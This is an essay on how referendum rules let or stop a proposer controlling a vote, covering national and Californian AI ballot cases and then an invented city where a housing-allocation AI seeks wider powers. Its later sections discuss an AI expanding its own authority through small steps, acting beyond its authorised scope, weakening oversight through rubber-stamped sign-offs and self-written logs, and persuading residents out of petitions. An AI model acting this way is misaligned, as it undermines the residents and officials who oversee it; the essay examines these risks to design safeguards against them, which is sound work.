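Some people would take the decision away from the companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that far surpasses humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and until there is "strong public buy-in".

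If governments adopted the statement, the developers could not go ahead until the public agreed, so silence would block them. Facebook's users were in the opposite position, because its changes went ahead unless hundreds of millions of people objected.

But the statement does not explain how anyone would measure buy-in or who would declare that it existed. An opinion poll is the cheapest method, but the Slovenian votes on assisted dying suggest that people may support a principle and reject the particular text. A developer would find it easier to win a poll about "safe superintelligence" than one about a specific plan to build it. With referendums, someone would have to decide which countries must hold them, since a system built in one country would affect people in all of them. A government that could choose the date could also wait until the news about AI was good.

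The vagueness has a practical justification, because a short statement can attract people who would disagree about the details. The statement was also a call for a policy, not a draft law. But two signatories could agree on every word and still disagree about whether a 55 percent Yes vote in one national referendum had met the condition.

### Rival measures in California

California's popular initiative lets citizens force a vote, and an AI company cannot repeal that power. But companies can use initiatives too. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other firms that hire drivers through apps spent $200 million on a successful initiative that exempted them from a state employment law, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

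Ballotpedia (2025) reported that people had filed five initiatives on AI by December 2025. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed one in October, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill the group had written. It would have barred minors from using certain chatbots and let people claim damages for harm. On 5 December a lawyer filed another for OpenAI, which largely repeated a law Newsom had already signed. Critics called it a manoeuvre to block stronger protection.

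Under each initiative, if both passed, the one with more Yes votes would take effect. This can favour the weaker measure even when most voters prefer the stronger one. Suppose that 55 of 100 voters want the strong measure but think the weak one is better than nothing, 10 want only the weak one, and 35 want neither. If everyone votes sincerely, the weak measure wins by 65 Yes votes to 55. A Swiss-style tie-break question would prevent this. OpenAI's filing could still have helped voters if most of them thought the Common Sense measure went too far.

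They never had to choose, because on 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a joint initiative, which Common Sense Media (2026) described as its own text with OpenAI's support. It required developers to estimate users' ages, submit to independent safety audits and stop aiming advertisements at children. It left out a ban the group had proposed earlier on chatbots capable of erotic conversation with minors. CalMatters (2026) reported that the measure needed 874,641 signatures, the threshold for a constitutional amendment, but the state classed it as an ordinary statute, which needed 546,651.

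Other campaigners attacked the agreement. In March a coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative, arguing in a letter that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules". EPIC (2026), which signed the letter, objected that the initiative would lock narrow protections into law and limit families' right to sue. OpenAI seems to have already given up the campaign by then, since Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, had welcomed that decision in a February statement. The initiative formally failed in August for lack of signatures, according to the state's notice (Hackeling, *Failure of 2013, Related to Artificial Intelligence and Child Safety*, 2026). Common Sense's original had failed for the same reason in July.

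The dispute moved to the legislature, as the sponsors had hoped. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that James Steyer, the head of Common Sense, had told reporters in January that "in an ideal world" legislators would pass similar rules quickly. On 10 September Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law requires crisis support, age verification and parental controls, and makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output.

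Initiatives that never reached the ballot may have helped to produce this law, as Matsusaka's indirect channel would predict. Raine's death and his parents' lawsuit also put pressure on legislators, so it is impossible to say how much the initiatives added. The companies also had a large part in drafting the law. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI negotiated with the bill's authors, that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part as well, and that Anthropic got itself excluded because it does not allow users under 18. Even so, the companies had to bargain with legislators who could pass the bill over their objections. OpenAI would have needed only enough signatures and a majority of voters to pass an initiative of its own.

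### Two proposals on the companies' own powers

The other California initiatives dealt more directly with what AI companies may do. On 1 December 2025 a private citizen, Alexander Oldham, filed two. One would have created a seven-member AI Safety Commission that large developers had to notify before expanding the capabilities of their systems, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*. The commission could have limited an expansion if it found the company's safety plan inadequate. Voters would have decided only whether to create the commission, and its appointed members would have judged each expansion.

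Oldham withdrew both measures at the end of February, before the signature campaign had properly begun. He blamed "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had questioned whether he had links to the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the group behind another initiative, and he replied that he had never heard of it. Anthropic also opposed his measures. Oldham said he had only wanted to put an idea out for people to look at. This is mainly his account, and it is hard to know how far he would have got without the pressure.

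The coalition's initiative would have required the assets of charitable research organisations to keep serving their original charitable purpose, even after a transfer. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, was the obvious target. The coalition lacked money, so it published an open letter asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and other wealthy people to pay for the campaign. Ballotpedia puts the average cost of a Californian initiative in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature, which would be about $8.2 million for this one. The measure did not reach voters either, since none of the 14 propositions in the California Secretary of State's *Official Voter Information Guide* (2026) for the November election concerned AI.

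OpenAI could easily have paid such a sum. The coalition's most likely donors included Musk and Zuckerberg, who run companies that compete with OpenAI.

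## Which designs kept the proposer from controlling the vote

Facebook wrote the rules for its votes, drafted the texts and set the dates. No government in the cases above had quite as much control, though most had some of these powers. The first table lists who held each power before a vote. A dash means the process never got that far.

| Case | Who triggers | Who writes the question | Who sets the date | Who judges admissibility |
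|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Article 11 | President, on a proposal from the government or Parliament | Government or Parliament | President | Constitutional Council, within unclear limits |
| Colombia, consultation | President, with the Senate's consent | President | President | Council of State |
| Ireland | Constitution, for every amendment | Government, in practice | Government | Courts, for treaties |
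| Britain, 2011–2018 | Act of Parliament, for listed EU changes | Parliament | Parliament | Minister first, then courts |
| Switzerland | Constitution, citizens or eight cantons | Parliament, or citizens for an initiative | Federal Council | Parliament |
| Italy, repeal | 500,000 voters or five regions | Organisers, by deleting words | Government | Constitutional Court |
| Slovenia, veto | 40,000 voters | Parliament | Parliament | Constitutional Court |
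| Denmark, veto | A third of parliament | Parliament | Prime minister | Constitution exempts some subjects |
| Mexico, recall | 3 percent of voters | Fixed: stay or go | Electoral institute | Electoral institute |
| Venezuela, recall | 20 percent of voters | Fixed: stay or go | Electoral council | Electoral council and courts |
| Hungary, 2016 | 200,000 voters | Organisers | – | Election committee, then Kúria |
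| Facebook | 7,000 comments | Facebook | Facebook | Facebook |

The second table covers what it took to win, who could change the rules, and whether the proposer kept control.

| Case | Quorum or other condition | Binding? | Who can change the rule | Who ended up in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | None | Yes | Both chambers, then Congress or voters | President; no court stopped the 1962 vote |
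| Colombia | – | – | Congress or voters | Senate and court stopped the president |
| Ireland | None | Yes | Parliament and voters | Voters, on what the government proposes |
| Britain | – | – | Parliament | Parliament, which repealed the lock |
| Switzerland | Cantons too, for constitutional changes | Yes | Voters and cantons | Citizens and organised groups |
| Italy | Turnout above half | Yes | Parliament; opponents can usually demand a vote | Often whoever wants people to stay home |
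| Slovenia | No votes from a fifth of the electorate | Yes, for a year | Parliament; 30 deputies can demand a vote | Citizens |
| Denmark | No votes from 30 percent of the electorate | Yes | Parliament and voters | Unclear; the minority hardly ever uses it |
| Mexico | 40 percent turnout | If turnout is met | Congress and state legislatures | President's supporters |
| Venezuela | – | – | Electoral council made many of the rules | Authorities, who stopped the petition |
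| Hungary | Valid votes from half the electorate | If the quorum is met | Parliament | Opposition, after a court ruling |
| Facebook | 30 percent of active users | If the quorum is met | Facebook | Facebook, which abolished the vote |

The Irish government holds two of the four powers in the first table and still loses referendums. Who can change the rules for the vote distinguishes these cases better than any single power in that table. Voters must approve changes to the Irish, Swiss and Danish rules, and no government in those countries has taken over the vote or abolished it. Britain's Parliament and Facebook changed their rules alone, as did Nauru's parliament after voters had refused it a longer term.

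Putting the rule in a constitution isn't enough, though. Venezuela's constitution guaranteed the recall, but the electoral council and the courts that applied the guarantee could make it worthless. Mexico's institute was independent and did its job, but the president's supporters met the requirements for calling a vote.

A turnout quorum can work for or against a government, depending on who called the vote. Italian governments have used one to defeat petitioners, and *Citizens at the Polls* (Altman and Altman, 2025) describes how Hungarian and Polish oppositions used one to defeat governments. In April 2022 Viktor Orbán's government asked Hungarians four leading questions about sexual orientation, gender and children, including whether they supported the "promotion" of sex reassignment therapy for minors. Opponents urged people to spoil their ballots and about a fifth did, so only about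 47 percent of the electorate cast valid votes. In October 2023 Poland's ruling party put four questions to voters on the day of the parliamentary election. Turnout was 74 percent for the election but 41 percent for the referendum, because many opponents refused the referendum ballot.

This suggests requiring a quorum when a government chooses to hold a vote and dropping it when citizens force one. Even with a quorum, a government could have reasons to call a loaded vote. Critics of the Polish referendum thought its main purposes were to bring out the ruling party's supporters and to get round limits on campaign spending, and a referendum can do both even if its result is void.

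These twelve cases can suggest an explanation but not test one, because they were chosen for being instructive and the countries where the rules held up best are also rich, stable democracies with independent courts.

### What counts of referendums can show

Egger and Magni-Berton sorted the main national votes of 2024 and 2025 into those that the law required or citizens forced and those that took place only because the people in power chose to hold them. Every vote in the first group was in a country that met what they call the basic requirements of a liberal regime, compared with 55 percent in the second. The countries in the second group that did not meet those requirements included Gabon, Guinea, Kazakhstan and Qatar.

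Altman and Altman counted 73 national votes in 2022 and 2023, treating each question as a separate vote. Thirty-one were mandatory referendums, 18 were veto or repeal referendums, 15 were government-called, eight were popular initiatives and one was a Swiss counter-proposal. They scored the countries from 1 for a closed autocracy to 6 for a liberal democracy, using ratings from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy. Countries with government-called votes averaged 2.4, those with mandatory referendums 3.78, those with popular initiatives 4.8 and those with veto or repeal referendums 5.8.

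The ranking agrees with Egger and Magni-Berton, but it is based on few cases. Only five countries held government-called votes, and without Poland their average would fall to 1.75. Mandatory referendums also look less reassuring here, because Belarus, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Mali, Serbia and Uzbekistan each held one, and V-Dem rated all six as autocracies.

Which designs appear to keep the proposer from controlling the vote depends heavily on how researchers classify each vote. Altman and Altman class the Belarusian vote as mandatory, although President Lukashenko ordered it to consolidate his power after mass protests. They count Mexico's recall as a popular initiative, while noting that the president orchestrated it. They also class eight Ecuadorian questions as mandatory referendums, whereas Egger and Magni-Berton class Ecuador's votes of 2024 and 2025 as government-called.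 Classing every vote with a strongman behind it as a plebiscite would make the other types look less open to control by strongmen.

Altman and Altman report a correlation of 0.922 (1 would be perfect) between V-Dem's measure of electoral democracy and an index of direct democracy. The index combines how easily a vote can start, how easily a proposal can pass, and how much the result matters. Egger and Magni-Berton present the correlation as a link between a country's level of democracy and its capacity for direct democracy. But Altman and Altman report it "on a global scale", beside a chart of both measures since 1900, so it seems to compare two world trends rather than one country with another. Both trends rose in the 1970s and 1990s and have recently levelled off, and two things that grow over the same century will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other.

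The index also adds all four kinds of vote together, so it cannot show that one trigger is better than another. Altman and Altman suspect that initiatives strengthen democracy and that plebiscites may weaken it, but they leave that question for other work.

*The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival* (2023), which uses data from 1946 to 2008, finds that dictatorships that hold referendums last longer. The paper suggests that a big Yes vote makes opponents unsure how many others share their views, so they hide their opinions and find it harder to organise. It also suggests that such a vote shows rivals within the regime that the leader controls the agenda, which makes a coup less likely.

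None of these findings shows that the trigger causes the difference. The regime often determines the trigger. Altman (2010), in *Direct Democracy within Nondemocratic Regimes*, points out that collecting signatures honestly is almost impossible in a dictatorship. Citizen-forced votes would therefore be more common in democracies even if they did nothing for democracy. Independent courts and a free press could also produce both honest referendums and liberal government.

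Dictators also choose whether to use plebiscites. Nicolae Ceauşescu in Romania and Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines used them repeatedly, while Suharto in Indonesia did not. Penadés and Velasco-Monje (2024), in *Authoritarian personalism, institutional constraints, and plebiscitary rule*, examined every autocracy since 1945. Their evidence fits the idea that personal rulers hold frequent plebiscites when a legislature or other institutions can obstruct them. A ruler who expects to win is more likely to call a vote, and the reasons he expects to win may also keep him in office. A regime that lasts thirty years also has more chances to hold a plebiscite than one that lasts three, so any comparison of how long regimes last with and without plebiscites has to allow for this.

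A better test would follow countries that changed who can call a vote and compare them with similar countries that did not. Mali, a discouraging early case, made referendums on constitutional amendments mandatory in 2023, when V-Dem rated it a closed autocracy.

### The case for votes that citizens start

Whatever the statistics can prove, there is an argument for letting citizens rather than politicians call referendums. In *The Institutional Design of Referendums*, Cheneval and el-Wakil (2018) argue that referendums can contribute to democracy when they are citizen-initiated and legally binding. Citizen initiation stops leaders from choosing a convenient moment and question, and a binding result stops them from ignoring the answer.

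Most countries do not meet the first condition consistently. In *Dealers of Direct Democracy*, Singh (2025) uses International IDEA data to report that 171 countries have some form of direct democracy and that elected representatives can start a vote in 131 of them. Singh models a leader who wants re-election and calls a referendum only when it improves the odds. A win can make the leader more popular. A referendum can also settle an issue on which the leader disagrees with most voters, so that the issue no longer counts in the general election. This is why a leader may even call a vote they will probably lose.

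A model by Buisseret and Van Weelden, summarised by Egger and Magni-Berton, gives some support to the case for binding votes. In the model, a weak party may call a non-binding vote to split its stronger opponent's supporters, because the result reveals a division without settling it. The Slovenian manoeuvres over defence spending and NATO look much like this.

Taken literally, though, the first condition would rule out Ireland's referendums, which citizens do not start but which have restrained governments as well as any in the tables. The more important condition is that the proposer cannot decide whether to hold the vote. Mandatory referendums meet it as well as petitions do, although they give voters no way to raise a subject that politicians would rather avoid.

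Matt Qvortrup takes a similar position in *Understanding Referendums* (2025). According to Egger and Magni-Berton, he finds that votes called by governments tend to favour elites, while mandatory and citizen-forced votes are more likely to check elites but can also be appropriated. His examples of votes that checked elites are the Italian repeal vote that ended Silvio Berlusconi's legal immunity and Ohio's 2023 abortion initiative. Mexico's recall is a clear example of appropriation.

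### Money, fatigue and minorities

Businesses, like presidents, can use petitions for their own ends. From 2000 to 2020, campaigns on Californian ballot measures spent $4.2 billion, compared with $1.5 billion spent by campaigns for both houses of the state legislature, according to *Direct Democracy Backsliding, 1955–2024* (Matsusaka, 2025). In Ohio, gambling interests sponsored a 2009 proposal that allowed casinos on specific parcels of land that the sponsors controlled.

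A company has a reason to file a veto petition, even with no hope of winning the vote, if delaying the law is worth more than the petition costs. In California, a law is frozen as soon as the organisers submit their signatures. Business groups used this against a ban on oil drilling near homes and schools, and against a law creating a council to set fast-food wages.

The usual reply is that money influences legislatures too, so the question is whether initiatives make things better or worse. For Switzerland, Egger and Magni-Berton cite a study by Markus Wagner, who compared 399 survey questions with policy from 1972 to 2017. He found that initiatives raise subjects that people with middle levels of income and education care about. But only the preferences of the affluent and highly educated had an independent effect on which proposals became law, as in every other country researchers have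 studied. American results are somewhat more encouraging. New America's *A Case for Responsibly Expanding Citizen-Led Policymaking in the United States* cites several studies suggesting that states with initiatives more often produce outcomes majorities support.

Rules aimed at paid signature collectors can hurt volunteers more. A Californian bill of 2023, AB 421, would have required volunteers to collect at least 10 percent of the signatures on a veto petition. It would also have cut the time for collecting signatures on an initiative from 180 days to 90, so organisers proposing an ordinary statute would have had to collect about 6,000 a day instead of 3,000. A well-funded campaign could hire more collectors, but a volunteer group probably could not find twice as many volunteers. The legislature removed all the bill's main provisions before passing it. Italy's online platform seems a better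 answer, because it lowers the cost of collecting signatures for everyone.

Voting on many questions may also tire voters. In 2024 Swiss voters decided on six initiatives and six challenged laws, and turnout on one of the voting days was about 45 percent. Petitpas and Sciarini, whose work Egger and Magni-Berton review, followed voters through two campaigns in California and two in Switzerland. As the campaigns went on, voters learned more and their votes matched their policy preferences more closely. California's long ballots could weaken this match, which is a reason to limit the number of questions on one day.

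The related complaint that voters know too little to decide policy applies to elections too. el-Wakil, in *How Competent Should Voters be in Referendum Processes?*, argues that choosing a policy is neither harder nor more important than choosing a candidate, so voters have no extra duties in a referendum. She does place extra duties on people who sign petitions, because they act on behalf of everyone else when they help force a vote, and she argues that they should know enough to justify signing. Many who signed for Mexico's recall would struggle to meet this standard.

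Harm to minorities is a more serious objection, and the evidence is mixed. In one study that Egger and Magni-Berton review, Anna Krämling examined more than 500 referendums and found that ethnic and sexual minorities benefited from direct democracy, especially when votes were binding and required no quorum or supermajority. But people who cannot vote are at a disadvantage in any referendum about their rights. Koukal, Schafer and Eichenberger studied Swiss votes on lowering the voting age from 20 to 18 and found that direct democracy made existing voters less willing to extend the vote.

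Krämling's result is surprising because people often defend quorums and supermajorities as protection for minorities. One possible reason is that many of these votes were about extending rights, where a high bar makes it harder to end an existing exclusion. Where a proposal would take rights away, an independent court can review it before the vote. Ending citizens' power to force a vote would not remove the danger to minorities, since Hungary's government called the 2022 vote on sexual orientation and gender.

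### Legislatures try to narrow the right

American state legislatures have repeatedly tried to make initiatives and referendums harder to use. Matsusaka's count of the constitutional amendments they proposed covers 26 states through 2024 and includes 78 restrictions, 17 expansions and 15 neutral or unclear changes. The most common type of restriction, with 28 proposals, was a requirement for more signatures or a wider geographic spread of them. Others limited the subjects a measure could address, shortened the time for collecting signatures or raised the share of votes needed to win.

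That is more than four proposed restrictions for each proposed expansion. Voters approved 56 percent of the restrictions and 82 percent of the expansions, so 44 restrictions and 14 expansions became law, or about three to one.

Matsusaka doesn't assume every restriction is bad, since a higher threshold may keep frivolous proposals off the ballot. His count also leaves out ordinary laws, which need no popular vote. Ballotpedia's *Analysis of 2024 changes to laws governing ballot measures* counted 332 bills on initiatives, referendums and recalls that year, of which 41 became law in 19 states. These figures include changes that loosen the rules as well as changes that tighten them.

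Republican-controlled legislatures proposed 50 of the 78 restrictions, and Democratic-controlled ones largely stopped proposing them after 2000. Matsusaka tested whether legislators restrict initiatives strategically, when they expect to stay in power while voters turn against them. He found little evidence that they do, but says his measures may be too weak to detect it.

Some cases look plainly strategic. In 2023, when an abortion-rights initiative was heading for Ohio's November ballot, Republican legislators called a special election in August on Issue 1, an amendment that would have raised the share of votes needed to change the constitution from 50 to 60 percent. One sponsor, Secretary of State Frank LaRose, said it was "100% about keeping a radical, pro-abortion amendment out of our constitution". Voters rejected Issue 1 and approved the abortion amendment three months later. In North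 Dakota, voters imposed term limits on the governor and legislators by initiative. Less than three months later, legislators introduced a resolution to raise the signature requirement and require such initiatives to pass twice, according to the State Democracy Research Initiative's *Direct Democracy in State Court*.

A rule that legislators can change alone will probably become harder to use over time, whether they act from self-interest or from a sincere distrust of initiatives. Protecting the trigger rule from the proposer therefore matters as much as the rule's content. Requiring voters' approval has given protection, stopping 34 of the 78 restrictions. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reported before the November 2024 elections that voters had almost always rejected such restrictions over the previous five years. Arizona's voters then rejected Proposition 134,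 which in the institute's view would have made citizen initiatives virtually impossible.

A legislature can also weaken the right by doing nothing. Mississippi's constitutional initiative is no longer in force, and its legislature has failed in three consecutive sessions to restore it.

Entrenchment protects bad rules as well as good ones. Italy's turnout quorum and Lithuania's approval quorum have survived partly because they are hard to change. But American voters have accepted more than half of the restrictions and most of the expansions put to them, so requiring a vote does not prevent change.

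A further safeguard would be to apply any rule change only to petitions started after it. Issue 1 could not then have affected the abortion initiative, and the sponsors of Issue 1 would have had less reason to hold a special election in August.

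## Applying the designs to an AI system that seeks more authority

None of the votes described so far decided what an AI system may do, so applying them to one means reasoning by analogy. The example used here is an invented city of one million people where an AI system allocates public housing. The system ranks applicants and recommends a household for each empty flat, and a housing officer signs off every decision. A company operates the system under a contract with the city council. The lessons drawn from this example are arguments, not findings. Research results and published proposals are attributed by name.

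Suppose the city considers letting the system sign tenancy agreements without an officer, consult police records, spend the repairs budget or start evictions. The company would gain a bigger contract. If the system's developers trained it to shorten the waiting list, it will often do better with more data and fewer people able to overrule it, so its recommendations may favor expanding its role even if it has nothing like ambition. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, the best strategies for reaching a goal tend to acquire and keep power. The trigger for a vote should therefore not depend on the company or the system.

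### When the operator chooses the moment

If the company may ask residents for more authority whenever it likes, it will ask after a winter in which waiting times fell, not after a newspaper has found families wrongly struck off the list. It can ask whether the city should use modern technology to house people faster, because that vote is easier to win than one about evictions. If it expects to lose, it can go to the council instead, much as French presidents went to Congress. Letting the council call the vote would be somewhat better, but the council chose the company and may already have budgeted for the savings.

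Unlike most governments, the company can also change what happens after a No. It could announce that it will stop supporting the current version next year, so that residents must choose between wider powers and no working system. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the worse the outcome after a No, the more the proposer can get. The contract should oblige the company to keep the current version running for, say, two years after a No. The city should also keep enough trained officers to allocate flats by hand.

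Another design relies on the system to call a vote itself when a task exceeds its authority, but this fails when the system misjudges the limits of its authority, because it then sees no reason to call one. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of a model that tended to act beyond its authorised scope in internal tests.

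The city can put the trigger outside the system. Its treasury can refuse payments above the limit, and its police can refuse requests for records. Officials would see each refusal without the system's help. The system could still flag doubtful cases, as long as nothing depended on those flags. Rost warns that separate checks start to fail together when they all rely on the same capacity for oversight. That would happen here if the auditors, the council and the courts all worked from logs the system wrote.

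### A list of changes that need a vote

A mandatory referendum would take the choice of whether to hold a vote away from the company. The city would list the changes that require a vote, including changes to the list itself, which Britain's referendum lock did not cover. Somebody would still have to decide whether each change is on the list, and some cases would probably be disputed.

| Listed change | Clear case | Disputed case |
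|---|---|---|
| New power to act without sign-off | The system signs tenancy agreements itself | An officer still signs, but approves 400 recommendations a day |
| New data | The system gets access to police records | The system infers illness from repair requests it already handles |
| Longer mandate | The contract runs for eight years instead of four | The council signs a second four-year contract with the same company |
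| Change to the list | The council deletes an item | The company rewrites the manual that defines "sign-off" |

An officer who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If that is too little time to check them, the power to decide has moved to the system without anyone changing a rule. A low rate of overruling doesn't prove this, since the system may be right. The city could test it by occasionally inserting recommendations that are plainly wrong. If officers approve most of them, their sign-off isn't a real check, and the city should treat the system as acting alone.

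The company knows most about each change but has an incentive to call it minor. An independent commissioner would be a better judge of that, and any resident should be able to appeal the decision to a court. The change should stay off until the ruling, because otherwise residents would need to be as lucky as Raymond Crotty, who won a last-minute injunction.

Lawmakers can leave less room for argument about which systems a rule covers by using numbers. A bill before the US Congress would pause work on AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a federal review process exists, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, but for no licences or audits for models below a significant capability threshold.

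These thresholds measure how a developer trained a model or how capable it is, not what it has permission to do. The housing system might fall far below both. But a modest model that can start evictions matters more to a tenant than a highly capable one that only answers questions, so the city's list should be based on a system's powers.

### Many small steps

Suppose the system may spend 100,000 euros a month on repairs without an officer's approval, and any rise in this limit of more than 10 percent needs a vote. The company asks the council for a 9 percent rise every month. No single rise needs a vote, but twelve of them multiply the limit by 1.09<sup>12</sup>, or about 2.81.

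| Number of rises | Limit (euros a month) | Rise since the previous month | Rise since the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 118,810 | 9% | 18.8% |
| 6 | 167,710 | 9% | 67.7% |
| 12 | 281,266 | 9% | 181.3% |

A cumulative cap would solve this by comparing each new limit with the last one voters approved, so the second rise would need a vote. A cap of 10 percent in any twelve months would be weaker, because ten annual rises of 10 percent still multiply the limit by about 2.6. The cumulative cap should allow for inflation, since at 3 percent a year, rises that only matched prices would exceed it in the fourth year. It should also cover everything the company's systems can spend without approval, or the company could avoid a vote by installing a second system with its own limit.

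Powers that can't be measured in numbers can grow in the same way. The system might first draft eviction letters for an officer, then send the routine ones, then file the court papers. Each step looks like a small improvement on the last. The commissioner should therefore compare the system's present powers with those that voters last approved, rather than with those it had last month.

### Letting residents force a vote

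A veto referendum needs less classification, because residents decide for themselves which changes matter. Suppose 10,000 signatures, or 1 percent of the population, force a vote if collected within 60 days. Organizers would need about 167 signatures a day. The right is useful only if the company publishes each change in words residents can understand and keeps it off until the 60 days have passed or the vote has taken place.

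Software changes more often than law does. If the company updates the system every week and each update has to wait 60 days, eight or nine will always be pending, and no volunteer group could study them all. Security fixes can't wait that long. The city could keep the system's permissions in a separate file that ordinary updates cannot alter, and apply the 60-day wait only to changes to that file. Changes that reduce the system's powers could take effect at once. An emergency extension of its powers could also take effect at once if it lapsed within weeks unless voters approved it. This would be a stricter version of the Swiss rule for urgent laws.

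An ordinary update might still matter a lot to applicants, for example by moving single parents down the list. Unlike a legislature, the city can test the change before it takes effect. It could run the old and new versions on the same waiting list and compare the first 1,000 households on each. If more than, say, 50 households differ, the update would go through the 60-day procedure too.

Most residents neither live in public housing nor want to, so under a turnout quorum the company could win because too few people voted, as Facebook did. Even Slovenia's rejection quorum, which requires a fifth of registered voters to vote No, might be too high. If the city has 700,000 registered voters, opponents would need 140,000 No votes, far more than the number of people the system affects directly. Meeting a quorum of 5 percent, or 35,000 No votes, would still show that the objection went beyond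 a small group of activists, and opponents would still need a majority of those voting.

People on the waiting list may also be afraid to sign a petition against the system that ranks them. The city's election office should make sure that neither the company nor the system can see the signers' names.

A 60-day veto can prevent only the problems that people foresee. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that consent is ongoing and that the public must be able to revoke it while a system is in use. Residents should therefore be able to force a vote on powers the system already has. The city could also make each new power expire after four years unless voters renew it.

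Expiry works only if the city can manage without the system. Rost argues that delegating power to bodies such as central banks works because legislatures or voters can monitor them, judge their performance and take the power back. If the city has dismissed its housing officers by the fourth year, residents will probably renew whatever the company offers.

### Signatures that cost almost nothing

*The AI Democracy Dilemma*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes a campaign in which AI tools find sympathetic voters and direct volunteers, so work that once took activists years takes days. In the essay's scenario, after the measure qualifies for the ballot, fake personas posing as mothers, soldiers and factory workers debate in local dialect across thousands of online forums, creating an illusion of consensus.

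The same tools could also help tenants with no money. But if anyone can find 10,000 willing signatories in a weekend, meeting the threshold no longer shows that people care enough to make an effort. The city might then have to raise the threshold, which would hurt groups that still collect signatures by hand.

Invented signatories are easier to deal with. Facebook counted comments from accounts, but that kind of trigger would now be nearly useless, because one person with a language model could write 7,000 different comments. Signing through a verified digital identity, as in Italy, prevents most of this. Where the city accepts paper signatures, it could check a random sample by contacting the people named. If organisers hand in 15,000 signatures and 70 percent of a sample of 500 prove genuine, the best estimate is 10,500 genuine signatures, with a margin of error from about 9,900 to 11,100.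 The office would then have to check more signatures before deciding. It should strike out only the false entries, or the company's supporters could defeat a petition by adding forgeries.

Identity checks do not stop invented people from arguing online about whether to sign. They also do not stop the company's real supporters from forcing an early vote at a moment that favors it, as the Mexican president's supporters did. An early Yes should therefore not prevent opponents from petitioning later.

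### Persuasion by machine

The best evidence on how well AI systems persuade comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group that chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

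The AI systems shifted opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

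Speed and volume seem to explain most of the advantage. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded more people, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

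Most of the effect did not last. In September 2026 the researchers went back to participants from the first three experiments, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. The researchers did not measure the effect after a few weeks, which matters more for a vote. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few voters would spend fifteen minutes talking to a stranger's chatbot.

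Applicants, however, already have to deal with the housing system, perhaps every week, unlike a stranger's chatbot. The system could also do the most damage before any vote. Suppose 12,000 residents would sign a petition and the system talks slightly more than one in six of them out of it. The petition falls just short of 10,000, the change takes effect, and the rest of the city never hears the argument. A campaign before a referendum, by contrast, is public, so opponents can answer it.

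The contract should forbid the system from discussing a petition or a vote, except to direct people to the election office. The company should also be barred from using other chatbots to discuss them, or at least be limited to short, slow messages, which removed the advantage in the experiments. The city can't enforce such limits on everyone, but it can fix voting dates in advance so that the company can't time a vote to follow its campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that cheap persuasion could help small groups compete with better-funded rivals, which is a reason to restrict the company but not the tenants.

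### Proposals for public consent, and their critics

Several writers want the public to decide much larger questions than housing. A column in Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, complains that nobody held a referendum before companies released powerful AI systems. Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence at all. Rost notes that some researchers consider it wrong to build superintelligence without humanity's consent.

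*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement on superintelligence. In the poll, 64 percent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 percent, some of whom may want fast development under better rules. The institute may be right about public opinion, but it wrote the demand, released the poll and interpreted the answer, and a developer could do the same.

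Critics of public votes have a reasonable case. In November 2026 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that nobody had voted on AI, and Amodei agreed that this made him uncomfortable. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) replies that voters should not get a say, arguing that fear outweighs other considerations when people vote on new technology, that elected representatives exist to filter such feelings, and that customers already vote through the market.

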